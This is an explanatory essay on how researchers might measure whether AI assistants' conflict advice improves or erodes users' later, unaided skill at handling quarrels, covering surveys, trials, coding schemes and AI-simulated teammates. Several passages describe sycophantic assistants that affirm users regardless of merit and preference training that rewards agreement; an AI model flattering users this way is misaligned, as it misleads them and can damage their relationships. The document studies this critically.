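# Measuring whether AI assistance leaves users better or worse at handling conflict later

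## What does it mean for an assistant to leave someone better at conflict?

AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude are chat programs that run on large language models. People use them for office work and to look things up, and also ask them what to do when they have fallen out with a partner, parent, friend or colleague. Few researchers have directly measured whether this help leaves people better or worse at handling later conflicts, including ones they face without an assistant.

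Ruth shares a flat with Callum. Since September his girlfriend has been staying four or five nights a week, and the electricity bill has gone up by a third. One Sunday evening Ruth says something sharp about it in front of the girlfriend. Callum calls Ruth petty and shuts his door. Ruth tells an AI assistant her side of the story and asks what to do. Twenty minutes later she has a message to send him in the morning.

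The app asks Ruth for a thumbs up or a thumbs down. Her answer is a session rating, which is a user's judgement of a conversation with an assistant, given during the conversation or just after it. Over the following week the quarrel ends, with Callum either paying towards the bill or giving notice. At Christmas, Ruth's sister angrily criticises her over lunch, and Ruth has to respond without her phone. How well she handles that is part of her later competence, meaning how well a person handles conflicts after using an assistant, especially without its help.

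Any of these can improve while another gets worse. Suppose the assistant tells Ruth that Callum is taking advantage of her and that she needs to set a firm boundary. She feels much better and gives the chat a thumbs up. She sends Callum a message that reads like a solicitor's letter, he stops speaking to her, and by November he has moved out. Suppose instead the assistant asks what she had said to Callum about the bill before that Sunday. She had said nothing for six weeks. It is eleven at night and the question irritates her, so she gives the chat a thumbs down and closes the app. In the morning she apologises to Callum for bringing it up in front of his girlfriend, and they settle the bill over breakfast.

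How the quarrel ends can also differ from how well Ruth handles later conflicts. The assistant might write a message so tactful that Callum gives way at once, but Ruth learns only that the assistant writes good messages. At the Christmas lunch she freezes, where a year earlier she would have blundered through and made up with her sister by the evening. Or the assistant might get her to rehearse the conversation in her own words. The talk with Callum still goes badly because he had already decided to leave, but Ruth learns she can raise a sore subject without starting with a list of grievances, and she does it again at Christmas.

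Invented cases show only that these outcomes can occur separately. Good advice may well please Ruth, settle the bill and teach her something, and we need evidence to know how often it does all three.

### Competence and its neighbours

Handling a conflict well roughly means saying what is wrong without contempt, understanding the other person's side, and reaching an agreement or parting without needless damage. It also includes repair, which means mending the relationship afterwards, such as by apologising or changing one's behaviour. A person can win a conflict while handling it badly, as Ruth would if she got every penny out of Callum by frightening him.

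The message to Callum shows how well Ruth and the assistant perform together, but not how well Ruth performs alone. In *Do technologies make us smarter?*, Salomon and Perkins (2013) made this distinction for technology in general, separating effects *with* a tool, meaning what people achieve while they use it, from effects *of* the tool, meaning how using it affects their own minds. A pupil with a calculator gets more sums right, but may be better or worse at arithmetic without one. To find the assistant's effect on Ruth herself, researchers need an unaided test, a measurement they make when the person has no access to AI help.

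How Ruth handles conflict without her phone matters because a lot of quarrelling happens aloud, in kitchens and meetings, faster than anyone can type. It hardly matters for quarrels by text message, since she always has the phone with her. Transfer, the use of a skill in situations or with people that differ from those in which the person learned it, also matters. A skill that only helps Ruth discuss electricity with Callum is worth less to her than one she can also use with her sister.

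Relationship satisfaction is at best a proxy for competence at handling conflict. It is easier to measure, because researchers can ask people how content they are with a relationship, but it also depends on the other person and on luck. Ruth may grow more content because Callum's girlfriend found her own flat, or because Ruth has given up raising anything at all. And a person who handles a conflict well will sometimes conclude that the arrangement cannot work and end it decently.

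Well-being is an even looser term, because researchers use it in different ways. *Position* (Anderson, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) uses it to mean how far an interaction supports someone's functioning and life outcomes over the longer run, rather than their mood in the moment. Later competence at handling conflict could count as part of that. *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) measured well-being with survey questions about how participants were feeling. Answers to those questions can change for many reasons unrelated to conflict, and someone who has just handled a difficult conversation well may feel worse for days.

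### How many people ask

Estimates of how many people are in Ruth's position depend a good deal on how pollsters word the question. In February 2026, 10% of US adults said they ever used chatbots for emotional support or advice, according to Pew Research Center's *Search and work are the most common uses for chatbots* (2026). The share ranged from 20% of people aged 18 to 29 to 2% of those aged 65 and over, according to Pew's *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support* (2026).

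The figure is higher when the question is broader. In Elon University's *The Rise of AI Companions* (2026), 27% of US adults who use the internet had used a language model for a personal or social purpose, including entertainment, in the previous six months. Of this group, 53% agreed that they turn to AI for advice on handling difficult situations with other people. That is about 14% of all online adults. In the same group, 29% had used it to talk about problems in their personal relationships and 26% about problems in their work relationships.

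*Large Language Models in the UK* (Enock and Margetts, 2026) surveyed 2,002 adults in Britain in December 2025. Of those who used a chatbot at least weekly, 31% used it at least occasionally for personal and emotional support. The questionnaire's examples of such support were talking through relationship problems and getting help with important decisions. Of respondents overall, including people who seldom or never used chatbots, 38% trusted chatbots at least somewhat on personal relationships, compared with 90% who trusted friends and family.

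Companies' own logs count conversations or messages instead of people. For *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026), Anthropic sampled a million conversations with its assistant, Claude, from March and April 2026. In about 6% of them, people wanted guidance about their own lives, and 12% of those conversations were about relationships, or about 0.7% of the sample. OpenAI's category for ChatGPT, "self-expression", is wider and includes casual chat and personal reflection as well as relationship advice. Newsday reported that it made up 9% of ChatGPT messages in June 2026, more than double its share in August 2024.

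### The basic terms of an experiment

We can't tell from this whether Ruth gets better at conflict. "Better" has to mean better than she would have been if she had never opened the app, and nobody can observe how Ruth would have turned out without it. Comparing people who ask assistants for advice with people who don't doesn't solve this, because the people who ask may have worse flatmates, or may be people who think hard about their quarrels anyway.

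Random assignment deals with this by letting chance decide who uses the assistant, so the groups start out alike on average, even in ways nobody thought to measure. If the groups later differ by more than chance would readily produce, the assistant is the likely reason.

Researchers judge an effect against a comparison group, so what that group did determines what a study can show. Luettgau and colleagues had 2,302 people in the UK talk to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, for 20 minutes. Most discussed a problem with their health, career or relationships, while a randomly chosen comparison group chatted about hobbies. Two to three weeks later, 75.6% of the advice group said they had followed the chatbot's advice, but so did 59.5% of the hobby group. The two groups did not differ in well-being by then. Because both groups talked to the chatbot, Luettgau and colleagues could test only whether discussing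 a problem with a chatbot does more for people than a pleasant chat with one. To learn whether it does more than talking to a friend, or than using no chatbot at all, they would have needed other comparison groups. They also did not test how anyone handled a conflict, so the effect on later competence remains an open question.

To say how large a difference is, researchers often use an effect size called d: the difference between two group averages, divided by the spread of scores within the groups. The spread is the standard deviation, roughly how far a typical person sits from the average. Say that 200 people take part in an experiment, half of them with an assistant, and that a month later each has an argument with an actor while observers give marks out of 100. The assistant group averages 63, the comparison group averages 60, and the spread is 15. Then

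d = (63 − 60) / 15 = 0.2

If the scores follow a bell curve, a d of 0.2 means the average member of the assistant group scores higher than about 58% of the comparison group, compared with 50% if there were no effect and 79% if d were 0.8. An effect as small as 0.2 is hard to distinguish from chance. With 100 people in each group, a gap at least this big, in either direction, would appear about 16% of the time even if the assistant had no effect. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true d of 0.2, researchers need nearly 400 people per group.

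*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) reports a real d of that size. Sycophancy is an AI system's tendency to affirm users and their actions whether or not this is warranted. For three weeks, participants discussed personal matters with a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot, or used none. At the end, the sycophantic group rated their satisfaction with their real social lives at 5.51 out of 7, against 5.70 in the neutral group, a d of 0.20. Yet they had rated their sessions as more helpful than the neutral group did. This is at least close to one of Ruth's splits, with higher ratings in the chat and a worse outcome outside it. But the outcome was satisfaction, and a person can be less satisfied with friends and family without being any worse at arguing with them.

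Ibrahim and colleagues also preregistered their studies, meaning that they put their planned measures and analyses on record before collecting the data. A researcher who tries 20 unrelated measures of something that has no effect, and counts as a finding any result that chance would produce one time in 20, has a 64% chance of at least one false finding. Preregistration helps guard against this by letting readers see which results the researchers had predicted. Ibrahim and colleagues had listed social satisfaction in advance as an exploratory measure, so it deserves somewhat less weight than a main prediction would.

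### What preference training rewards

Developers do not run a three-week trial every time they want to know which of two answers is better. They ask someone to pick. A model writes two replies to the same message, say Ruth's. Reply A tells her that Callum is taking advantage of her, and reply B asks what she had said to him before Sunday. A rater reads both and chooses one. From a great many such choices the developers commonly fit a second model, a reward model, which gives any reply a score r. In the usual formula,

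probability that a rater prefers A to B = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

so equal scores mean an even chance, and a reply that is one point ahead wins about 73% of the time. The developers then adjust the assistant so that it produces higher-scoring replies. The score is a training signal, a score that a training process pushes a model to raise. Some methods skip the reward model and adjust the assistant on the choices directly, but the information going in is the same.

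All of that information dates from before Callum has read anything. The rater, who is usually not Ruth, never learns whether he moved out or how Christmas lunch went. If reply A wins the comparison and then ruins the tenancy, its score doesn't change. This kind of training can favour later competence only to the extent that raters can tell, from the text alone, which reply will help Ruth more in the coming months.

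Anderson and colleagues point out that the method works well where people can judge success on the spot, as with code that either runs or doesn't. With a quarrel, the rater has little to go on except how the reply reads, and people tend to like agreement. When Ibrahim and colleagues gave participants a choice of three chatbots, 54.6% picked the sycophantic one. Anderson and colleagues add that there is commercial pressure in the same direction, since companies earn more from continued use even when a user would be better off with less of it. They argue from how the training works and what companies get paid for, and did not test how the training affects people's conduct in a quarrel.

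An AI model can also rate replies, using written standards rather than personal preference. To make Claude less sycophantic about relationships, Anthropic had it write two replies to each of a set of invented scenarios. A separate copy of Claude then graded them against the company's constitution, a document on how Claude should behave. This kind of grader can mark reply A down even if Ruth would have enjoyed it, but it has no information about what Ruth did next. Anthropic acknowledges that chat transcripts limit what it can learn about how people acted on the guidance, and suggests follow-up interviews with users.

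## How is skill at handling conflict measured?

Researchers can measure how well someone handles conflict by asking them, testing what they know, watching them argue, asking the people they argue with, or having them keep a diary. Psychologists used all of these methods long before AI assistants existed. The methods often give different results for the same person, so a study's findings can depend on which one the researchers chose.

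### Questionnaires

The easiest method is to ask people how they handle conflict. In the Dutch Test for Conflict Handling (DUTCH), people rate 20 statements about what they do in a conflict at work or school, from 1 ("not at all") to 5 ("almost always"). Four statements belong to each of five styles: forcing, yielding, avoiding, compromising and problem solving. For example, "I push my own point of view" belongs to forcing. Adding the four ratings for each style gives a score from 4 to 20, and there is no overall score. In *Self-Assessment* (2024), a printable version of the test, 17 or more is high for problem solving and 13 or more is high for avoiding. These scores describe habits more than skill, because a person can look for a solution that suits both sides in nearly every conflict and still be bad at finding one.

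The Interpersonal Competence Questionnaire comes closer to measuring skill. Its 40 items, written for college students, come from *Five Domains of Interpersonal Competence in Peer Relationships* (Buhrmester, Furman and colleagues, 1988). Eight of the items concern managing conflict, such as "being able to take a companion's perspective in a fight". Students rate themselves from 1 (poor) to 5 (extremely good), and the average of the eight answers is the conflict score. However, each point on the scale combines competence with comfort. A 1 means being poor at something and so uncomfortable with it that one would rather avoid it. It isn't clear which rating a student should choose if she handles quarrels well but hates them.

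Scores on this scale also change over time. When 31 students filled it in twice, four weeks apart, their two conflict scores correlated at 0.69, the lowest of the five domains. (A correlation, r, is 1 when two sets of scores rise and fall perfectly together and 0 when they are unrelated.) Students' ratings of how they handle conflict with friends and with romantic partners correlated at 0.78. This is some evidence that the skill transfers between relationships, but the same students answered the same items about both, which may have raised the correlation. They did not rate how they handle conflict with parents or colleagues.

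Andrew Christensen and Megan Sullaway wrote the Communication Patterns Questionnaire for couples. Each partner rates 35 items from 1, "very unlikely", to 9, "very likely". One item is "I criticize while my partner defends himself or herself". Under the *Scoring instructions for 2016 revised CPQ scoring*, seven items of this kind make up a score for demanding while the partner withdraws, and seven items with the roles swapped make up a score for the reverse. Another nine items make up a score for constructive communication. Six of these, such as whether both partners suggest compromises, count as answered. The other three concern avoiding the problem or pulling away from each other, so researchers subtract the answer from 10, and a 9 for avoiding the problem counts as 1.

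The constructive communication items describe what both partners do. So if Ruth had a boyfriend who kept stonewalling her, her score might hardly change even if she learned to raise problems calmly.

People also flatter themselves in self-reports. In *Validity of self-reported conflict handling preferences and the role of self-enhancement*, Johnson and Hall (2018) found that participants rated themselves as more constructive than a typical person, though less so than an ideal one. Learning about conflict can also change how people rate themselves. In *Rehearsal*, Shaikh, Chai and colleagues (2024) trained one group to handle conflict, partly by practising on a chatbot. This group later reported more forcing on the DUTCH test than the comparison group, even though they had used fewer threats in a live argument. Shaikh and colleagues suspect that practice had made them better at noticing their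 own forcing. If so, an assistant that taught people to notice their faults could look harmful on a questionnaire.

### Tests of knowledge and judgement

A knowledge test has right answers, so people can't raise their scores by overrating themselves. Shaikh and colleagues asked participants to name the strategy behind each of ten messages, including "How about we spend more time working on the scheduling process instead?" Participants answered first from memory and then from a list, for a total of 20 marks. But people who know the strategies don't always use them. Two participants who had practised with the chatbot got about three quarters of the answers right, yet in the live argument each tried only once to discuss what either side needed. One explained that the other person had been rude from the start and that they did not want to let that person win.

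In a situational judgement test, people read about a situation and choose what they would do. In an invented example, a colleague presents your slides as her own in a meeting, and you choose whether to correct her on the spot, speak to her afterwards, tell your manager, or let it go. The scorer compares the choice with an answer key, often one that experts have agreed on, so the result depends partly on who the experts were. Such tests can cover many situations in half an hour. However, *Predicting Actual Social Skill Expression from Personality and Skill Self-Concepts* (Breil, Mielke and colleagues, 2022) points out that they record how people believe they would act.

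People's descriptions of how they handle conflict match their other self-reports better than they match their behavior. Johnson and Hall gave two samples the DUTCH test, a self-report questionnaire on conflict styles, and nine written scenarios. DUTCH scores predicted how often people chose four of the five styles in the scenarios. When 56 pairs role-played a conflict, only the forcing score predicted how they behaved.

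### Watching people argue

Williamson and Chen (2025) write in *Current Theories and Epistemologies of Couple Communication Center White American Modes* that many researchers regard direct observation as the best method for studying how couples communicate. Researchers typically film a couple discussing a sensitive subject for about ten minutes, and trained coders score the recording against written rules. In *Empathic Accuracy and Observed Demand Behavior in Couples*, for instance, three coders used nine-point scales to rate how much people blamed their partners and how hard they pressed them to change.

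Other schemes label one remark at a time. The Interests-Rights-Power scheme is based on the idea that people in a dispute can discuss what each side needs, argue about who is in the right, or try to force the other side to give way. Jeanne Brett and two colleagues extended it to eight codes in 1998, and Shaikh and colleagues used that version.

| Code | Type | What the speaker does |
|---|---|---|
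| Interests | Cooperative | Mentions or asks about what either side wants, needs or worries about |
| Positive expectations | Cooperative | Points to common goals and expects a good outcome |
| Proposal | Cooperative | Suggests a concrete step that might settle things |
| Concession | Cooperative | Gives up an earlier position in response to a proposal |
| Facts | Neutral | Gives or asks for information about the dispute |
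| Procedural | Neutral | Opens the conversation or discusses how to hold it |
| Rights | Competitive | Appeals to a rule, a norm or a standard of fairness |
| Power | Competitive | Threatens or coerces |

Suppose Ruth finds Callum in the kitchen and asks if he has ten minutes to talk about the electricity bill (procedural). He replies that the tenancy agreement lets him have guests (rights). She tells him the bill has gone up by a third since September (facts). He says that if she keeps on about it he'll stop paying altogether (power). Instead of threatening him back, she says she is short of money this month and asks if he thinks she wants his girlfriend gone (interests). He admits that he does (interests). Ruth says they both like the flat and she is sure they can sort this out (positive expectations), and suggests splitting the bill three ways (proposal). Callum, who had refused to pay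 more than half, agrees (concession).

Ruth has made three cooperative remarks, two neutral ones and no competitive ones. Callum has made two cooperative and two competitive. A researcher can compare such counts between people who have used an assistant and people who haven't. Some remarks are harder to classify. If Ruth had said "You've been taking advantage of me for weeks", one coder might hear an appeal to fairness and code it as rights, while another might hear an attack and code it as power. The transcript also leaves out tone, so Callum's agreement counts as a concession even if he slams the door afterwards.

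Trained coders are expensive, which is one reason for the interest in AI scorers. People may also behave differently in front of a camera. Weitkamp, Constam and Bodenmann (2025), in *That's just typical!*, filmed 117 Swiss couples and then had each partner watch part of the recording alone. About 78% of the men and 70% of the women found their partner's behaviour typical, but nobody called the setting typical. Weitkamp and colleagues concluded that the laboratory resembles occasions when both partners have time and aren't stressed. Many quarrels start when partners are rushed and stressed. The recordings the couples reviewed were of conversations about stress from outside the relationship, so they don't show how typical a filmed argument is.

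### How closely coders agree

If two coders label the same argument differently, the score says as much about the coder as about Ruth. The simplest check is the percentage of labels on which they agree, but coders who guessed would agree some of the time too. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

Suppose two coders sort 100 of Ruth's remarks into cooperative and other, and agree on 85. If each coder calls half the remarks cooperative, they would agree on 50 by chance alone. Kappa is then (0.85 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.70, so the coders achieved 70% of the possible improvement over chance.

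The same 85% agreement is much less impressive when both coders give most remarks the same label. If each coder calls 90 of the 100 remarks cooperative, they would agree on 82 by chance (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82), and kappa falls to 0.17. Two members of Shaikh and colleagues' team reached a kappa of 0.74 with their eight codes.

Williamson and Chen warn that coders can agree with one another and still misread the people they are watching. In one study they describe, African American coders saw less conflict between African American mothers and daughters than other coders did, and came closer to the families' own ratings. But in another study, Black and white coders rated the emotions of Black and white couples in much the same way. Williamson and Chen think that narrow codes for particular behaviours may be less open to cultural bias than a general impression of a whole conversation,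 which is a point in favour of schemes that label single remarks.

### Reports from other people, and diaries

Callum and Ruth's sister have seen Ruth argue when no researcher was there, so they can rate her too. A researcher can reword a questionnaire item for them, for example as "How good is Ruth at taking your perspective in a fight?", and score their answers the same way as before. Buhrmester and colleagues found moderate agreement between students' ratings of their own competence and their roommates' ratings of them.

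Raters agree more about behaviour that is easy to see. In *A theory-based measure of conflict management strategies in the workplace* (De Dreu, Evers and colleagues, 2001), 78 psychology students took part in a negotiation. The students, their opponents and outside observers largely agreed about problem solving, forcing and yielding, but not about avoiding. This is probably because avoiding is hard to see, as when Ruth's six weeks of silence about the bill gave Callum nothing to notice. Similarly, *Assessing self–other agreement and dyadic adjustment in marital dyads* cites a meta-analysis of 341 studies of children's psychological problems, in which reports from parents, teachers and children correlated at only 0.28 overall, but more strongly for problems that others could easily see.

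Other people also have their own interests. Callum may think Ruth handles conflict well because she gave in, or badly because he is angry with her about something else.

In a diary study, Ruth would answer a few questions each evening for perhaps two weeks. One question might be "Did you disagree with anyone today, and if so, what did you do?", with boxes to tick for raising her voice, apologising or dropping the subject. The researcher might then work out the share of disagreements in which she apologised. The main advantage is that she reports on a particular quarrel while she still remembers it. Lorenz, Melby and Conger (2007) did not use diaries, but their study of 292 young couples suggests that this matters. Questionnaire reports of hostile behaviour matched observers' ratings about twice as closely when they covered the observed discussion as when they covered the past month.

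Still, a diary contains only Ruth's side, and two weeks may pass without a serious quarrel. Counting disagreements is especially risky, because a fall from five a week to one could mean that she has learned to settle them early or that she has stopped raising them.

### Do people know how well they behave?

Breil and colleagues put 137 first-year medical students through three five-minute scenes with professional actors. The students had to persuade someone who was distracted, comfort someone after a crisis, and give a hurried presentation to a cynical listener. Trained observers rated how assertive the students were in the first scene, how warm in the second, and how calm in the third. Afterwards the students rated themselves on the same scales.

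The two sets of ratings correlated at 0.44 for assertiveness, 0.22 for warmth and 0.24 for calm. The students had also rated their own social skills in questionnaires beforehand. Those ratings correlated less closely with the observed skills, at 0.31 for assertiveness, 0.10 for warmth and −0.13 for calm. Breil and colleagues could not distinguish the last two from zero.

None of these scenes was a quarrel, but the other studies suggest something similar about quarrels. Forcing was the only style that predicted behaviour in Johnson and Hall's role-plays, and it was one of the styles on which De Dreu and colleagues' students, opponents and observers agreed. People seem to know how hard they push better than they know how warm or calm they are, and Ruth needs warmth and calm at Christmas lunch.

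A low correlation can arise even if people aren't deluded about themselves. *Affective and interpersonal expression in young adults during simulated interviews* lists other possible reasons, including unreliable ratings and the difference between how a person usually behaves and how they behave in a few minutes of observation. Unreliable ratings explain little of Breil and colleagues' result, because their observers agreed closely and correcting for measurement error raised the correlations only slightly. But each student appeared in just one scene per skill, so someone who comforted the actor badly that day might do better with a friend.

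I think trials of AI assistants can show that people have become better at handling conflict only by observing their behaviour, ideally in several different arguments, because a questionnaire can show only that they feel more capable.

### Has one person changed?

Imagine that Ruth scores 13 for problem solving on the DUTCH test in September and 17 in December. On the printed bands she has gone from medium to high. But her answers would vary somewhat even if nothing about her had changed. The Reliable Change Index compares the change in a person's score with the variation that measurement error would produce:

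RCI = (later score − earlier score) / (SD × √2 × √(1 − reliability))

SD is the standard deviation of scores across people. Reliability measures how consistent the scores are, from 0 to 1. The formula includes √2 because both of Ruth's scores contain error. If the index is above 1.96 or below −1.96, there is less than a 5% chance that error alone would produce a change that large.

With an SD of 4 and a reliability of 0.80, the denominator is 4 × 1.41 × 0.45, or about 2.5. Ruth's score therefore needs to change by 1.96 × 2.5, or about 5 points, to count as reliable change. It changed by 4, so her new label may reflect only measurement error.

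Reliable change is no easier to detect on the conflict scale of the Interpersonal Competence Questionnaire. Buhrmester and colleagues reported an SD of roughly 0.6 and a four-week reliability of 0.69, so a person's score has to change by about 0.9 on a scale from 1 to 5 to count as reliable change. An average student, who scores about 3.5, would have to reach 4.4.

Change is easier to detect in groups than in individuals because errors tend to cancel out when scores are averaged. In a trial with 400 people in each group, an average gain of one point on the DUTCH scale could stand out even if few participants passed the five-point threshold. Someone who does pass it has not necessarily learned anything from an assistant, since Ruth's score, for example, might rise because she has a nicer flatmate.

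### When mending the relationship is the wrong aim

Most of these measures favour talking things through. Shaikh and colleagues, for example, treat the ideal result on the DUTCH test as high scores for problem solving and compromising and low scores for forcing, yielding and avoiding. That seems reasonable for a dispute over an electricity bill.

Suppose a woman's husband hits her when she contradicts him. She drops subjects, agrees with whatever he says, and one day leaves while he is at work. She would score high on avoiding and yielding on the DUTCH test. If she warned him that she would call the police, a coder using the Interests-Rights-Power scheme would mark the warning as power. The Communication Patterns Questionnaire includes an item on whether a partner pushes, slaps or hits, but none of the three revised scores include it, so a couple could score well for constructive communication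 while one of them was hitting the other.

The same problem arises when someone is being exploited. A waiter whose boss has not paid him for two months might cite his contract and threaten legal action. Both remarks count as competitive, even though he may be handling the conflict very well. Shaikh and colleagues acknowledge that their approach assumes both sides can settle things in good faith, and that disengaging is the right response to some conflicts.

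Trials can miss these cases altogether. In *The efficacy, feasibility, and technical outcomes of a GPT-4o-based chatbot Amanda*, Vowels, Vowels and colleagues (2025) excluded people who reported domestic violence or frequent emotional abuse from their trial of a relationship chatbot. This was sensible, particularly because the chatbot did not consistently identify safety concerns. But the trial therefore can't show how such people would fare, and nobody screens people before they use an ordinary assistant.

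### Cultures that differ over open disagreement

Williamson and Chen argue that the standard measures count following one culture's norms as skill. Researchers developed them mostly with white American couples, who tend to value saying plainly what is wrong. In much of East Asia, people more often hint, go through a third person or adapt to the other's wishes. Williamson and Chen cite focus groups in which Belgian participants saw disagreement between partners as inevitable, while Japanese participants thought couples could avoid it. A coder who rewards direct requests would give a lower score to a Japanese wife who got her point across through her mother-in-law.

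Translating a questionnaire isn't enough to show that it measures how people handle conflict. In *Psychometric Properties of the Chinese Version of the Brief Interpersonal Competence Questionnaire* (2022), Huang, Huang and colleagues gave a 15-item version to 1,705 people aged 10 to 24 in China. The items grouped into the same five domains as in the original, and people with higher scores reported better well-being. All of this came from self-reports, and nobody watched the participants in a conflict. By contrast, Williamson and Chen report that researchers in Iran interviewed couples and therapists, watched couples in a clinic, and added codes to an American coding scheme for behaviour it had missed, such as contempt for the partner's family.

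Even so, a widespread custom can work badly. Many of Williamson and Chen's examples show what people in a culture do and value, but not how their relationships turn out. To find out whether hinting works better than speaking plainly for couples in Osaka, researchers would have to follow them over time.

### One standard for everyone, or each user's own goals?

One answer to all this is to ask Ruth what she wants and judge the assistant by whether she gets it. She knows better than a researcher whether she wants to go on living with Callum. A woman planning to leave a violent husband would no longer lose marks for failing to make up with him, nor would a couple who prefer to let small things pass lose marks for doing so.

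But Ruth might want to frighten Callum into paying. If success means reaching her goal, an assistant that helped her do this would get a perfect score, and Callum's view wouldn't count. Her goal can also come from the assistant. If it spends half an hour telling her how badly Callum has treated her, she may decide that she wants him out. Researchers would also struggle to tell which of two assistants had done more good if they measured each person against a different goal.

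Writing the goal down before the first conversation would address some of this, but a person's goal can change for the better. Ruth might learn that Callum had no idea the bill had gone up, and stop wanting an apology. A strict comparison with her original goal would count that as failure.

It would be presumptuous to apply my own reading of these arguments to every culture, but a modest common standard seems defensible. It would assess whether people can describe the other side's view fairly, and whether they avoid threats and contempt when nobody's safety or basic rights are at stake. Researchers could report these results separately from progress towards the user's goals, and check for abuse before counting reconciliation as a success. If an assistant made Ruth better at getting her way but worse at understanding Callum, readers would then see both results instead of an average that could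 hide the decline.

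## Can an argument with AI characters serve as the test?

A trial needs about 800 people to detect an effect of d = 0.2. If each of them had three ten-minute arguments with an actor, the actors would spend 400 hours arguing, and coders would then have 2,400 recordings to label. Arguments with AI characters might offer some of the realism of actors at a cost closer to a questionnaire's. They can still serve as an unaided test, as long as nobody, human or AI, advises the participant during the argument.

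Researchers could also put ordinary people in a group and watch them, which is cheaper than hiring actors. But Ruth might get three easygoing strangers who agree with everything she suggests, and the researchers wouldn't learn how she handles conflict. If the strangers were quarrelsome, she might look worse at handling conflict than she is.

### Human pairs and scripted teammates

An international project called Assessment and Teaching of 21st Century Skills, or ATC21S, used human partners despite this problem. Pairs of students solved problems on linked screens, passing objects to each other and typing in a chat window. They could write what they liked, but how well each student did depended partly on their partner.

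In 2015, PISA, an international test of 15-year-olds, instead had about 125,000 students work on problems with computer characters whose lines the designers had written in advance. *Complex Problem Solving in Assessments of Collaborative Problem Solving* (Graesser, Kuo and Liao, 2017) describes an item in which a team plans an outing for foreign visitors and a teammate, Brad, complains that all the choices are boring. The student picks one of four replies, and gets credit only for the one that agrees the visitors should enjoy themselves but steers Brad back to the teacher's options. The characters bring the task back to the same point whatever the student picks, so every student faces the same decisions (OECD, *How does PISA measure students' ability to collaborate?*, 2017).

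Choosing replies from a list of four makes scores easy to compare, but recognising a tactful reply is much easier than thinking of one while Brad is being annoying. A rude reply also has no lasting consequences. The OECD, the intergovernmental body that runs PISA, had also asked the designers to leave emotion and personality out of the test.

### How Vantage produces a disagreement

With language models, participants can reply in their own words instead of choosing from a list. *Towards Scalable Measurement of Durable Skills* (Globerson, Keeling and colleagues, 2026) describes Vantage, an experimental test that Google Research released in April 2026. The participant does a task with three AI teammates, by typing or speaking, and one model writes the lines of all three. The model receives the scoring rubric and instructions to create situations that will reveal the participant's skill. To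 test conflict resolution, it can have a teammate start a disagreement and keep it going until the participant has shown how they deal with it. Globerson and colleagues compare this to a computerised exam that picks harder or easier questions based on the answers so far.

In one conversation, the group had to choose whether to argue for or against government regulation of social media. Zoe, an AI teammate, held out against regulation. The participant only asked who was on which side, which revealed little about how they would settle the disagreement, so the steering model had another AI teammate, Leo, ask how the group should decide.

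The main experiment involved 188 people in the United States, aged 18 to 25. Each had two conversations of about half an hour, and 373 conversations remained after technical problems. The tasks were the social media debate and the design of an experiment on paper towels. Random assignment determined whether the teammates' lines came from a model steering towards conflict, a model steering towards project management, or separate models with no steering.

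When the AI teammates were steered towards conflict, 85% of the conversations contained enough evidence to score conflict resolution, significantly more than when they were unsteered. Asking participants beforehand to pay attention to conflict resolution made no detectable difference. Unsteered AI characters may get along too well. *Evaluating Context Sensitivity of Collaboration Behavior in Multi Party Simulation Frameworks* (2026) found too little disagreement and tension in groups made up entirely of AI characters.

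Even with steering, 15% of the conversations yielded no score, which is a problem for trials. Globerson, Choudhury and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Entrepreneurial Skills by Practicing with AI*, planned to compare Vantage scores from before and after a business course, though not for conflict resolution. Only 37 students completed both tests, and only 24 of them had a valid score for every skill both times, so the team did not analyse the scores. In a trial about conflict, the people without scores might well be those who avoid conflict, and leaving them out would make their group look more skilled than it is.

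### From a transcript to a score

The rubric for conflict resolution has four parts, each with four levels. In shortened form:

| Part | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noticing the conflict | Carries on as if nobody disagreed | Admits it only when asked | Names a disagreement that others have voiced | Raises a difference before it turns into a dispute |
| Working out what it is about | Takes a disagreement about the task as a personal attack | Sees a right side and a wrong side | Finds out what people disagree about | Asks about the assumptions or values behind it |
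| Choosing a way to settle it | Stonewalls, dominates or insults | Uses one approach for every conflict | Suggests a vote or a compromise | Picks a method that suits this conflict |
| Managing feelings | Uses sarcasm or blame | Lets irritation show | Stays respectful | Calms people down and checks that they feel heard |

This rubric is for teamwork, and both tasks invite disagreement about the work. Ruth's quarrels with Callum and her sister, however, are about how people have treated each other. The steering may also make it hard to reach the rubric's top level for noticing a conflict, because a participant can hardly raise a disagreement early if Zoe opens with it.

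An AI scorer (a language model that rates a person's behaviour in a transcript against a written rubric) reads each of the participant's remarks 20 times. Each time, it either gives a level from 1 to 4 or reports no evidence of the skill. The remark gets the most common level, but if the scorer reports no evidence even once, the remark doesn't count. Suppose a participant asks Zoe whether she is worried about free speech or about who gets to decide. If the scorer gives this level 4 thirteen times and level 3 seven times, the remark gets a 4. If it gives level 4 nineteen times and reports no evidence once, the remark doesn't count.

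The rule is strict enough that if each of the 20 readings independently had a 3% chance of being "no evidence", a remark would drop out 46% of the time (1 − 0.97²⁰). This probably protects the score from stray guesses but also leaves out quieter ways of handling conflict, such as letting a provocation pass.

Finally, a statistical formula turns the labels for single remarks into a score for the whole conversation. Globerson and colleagues fitted the formula to human experts' ratings, and tested it on each conversation using a version fitted to all the others.

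### What agreement between scorers can show

Two education experts from New York University rated conversations with the same rubric. One expert rated roughly half of the 373 conversations, and both rated about 90 of those. Their agreement, measured with Cohen's kappa, ranged from 0.45 to 0.64, even after several rounds of practice. The range covers two skills and two decisions: whether a conversation contained enough evidence for a score, and which level it deserved. For the level, the team used a weighted kappa, which penalizes each disagreement by the square of the gap between the two ratings, so confusing a 1 with a 4 counts nine times as much as confusing a 3 with a 4.

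The AI scorer agreed with the experts about as well as they agreed with each other. This is useful because the scorer can rate thousands of conversations, more than the experts could. But the experts agreed only moderately, so one person's score from the AI still contains a good deal of noise.

Scoring more material from each person should reduce the noise. In a separate test of creativity, an AI scorer and human experts agreed with a kappa of 0.66 on single items, while their total scores per student correlated at 0.88 across 180 students. Scoring several arguments per person might make a conflict score more reliable in the same way.

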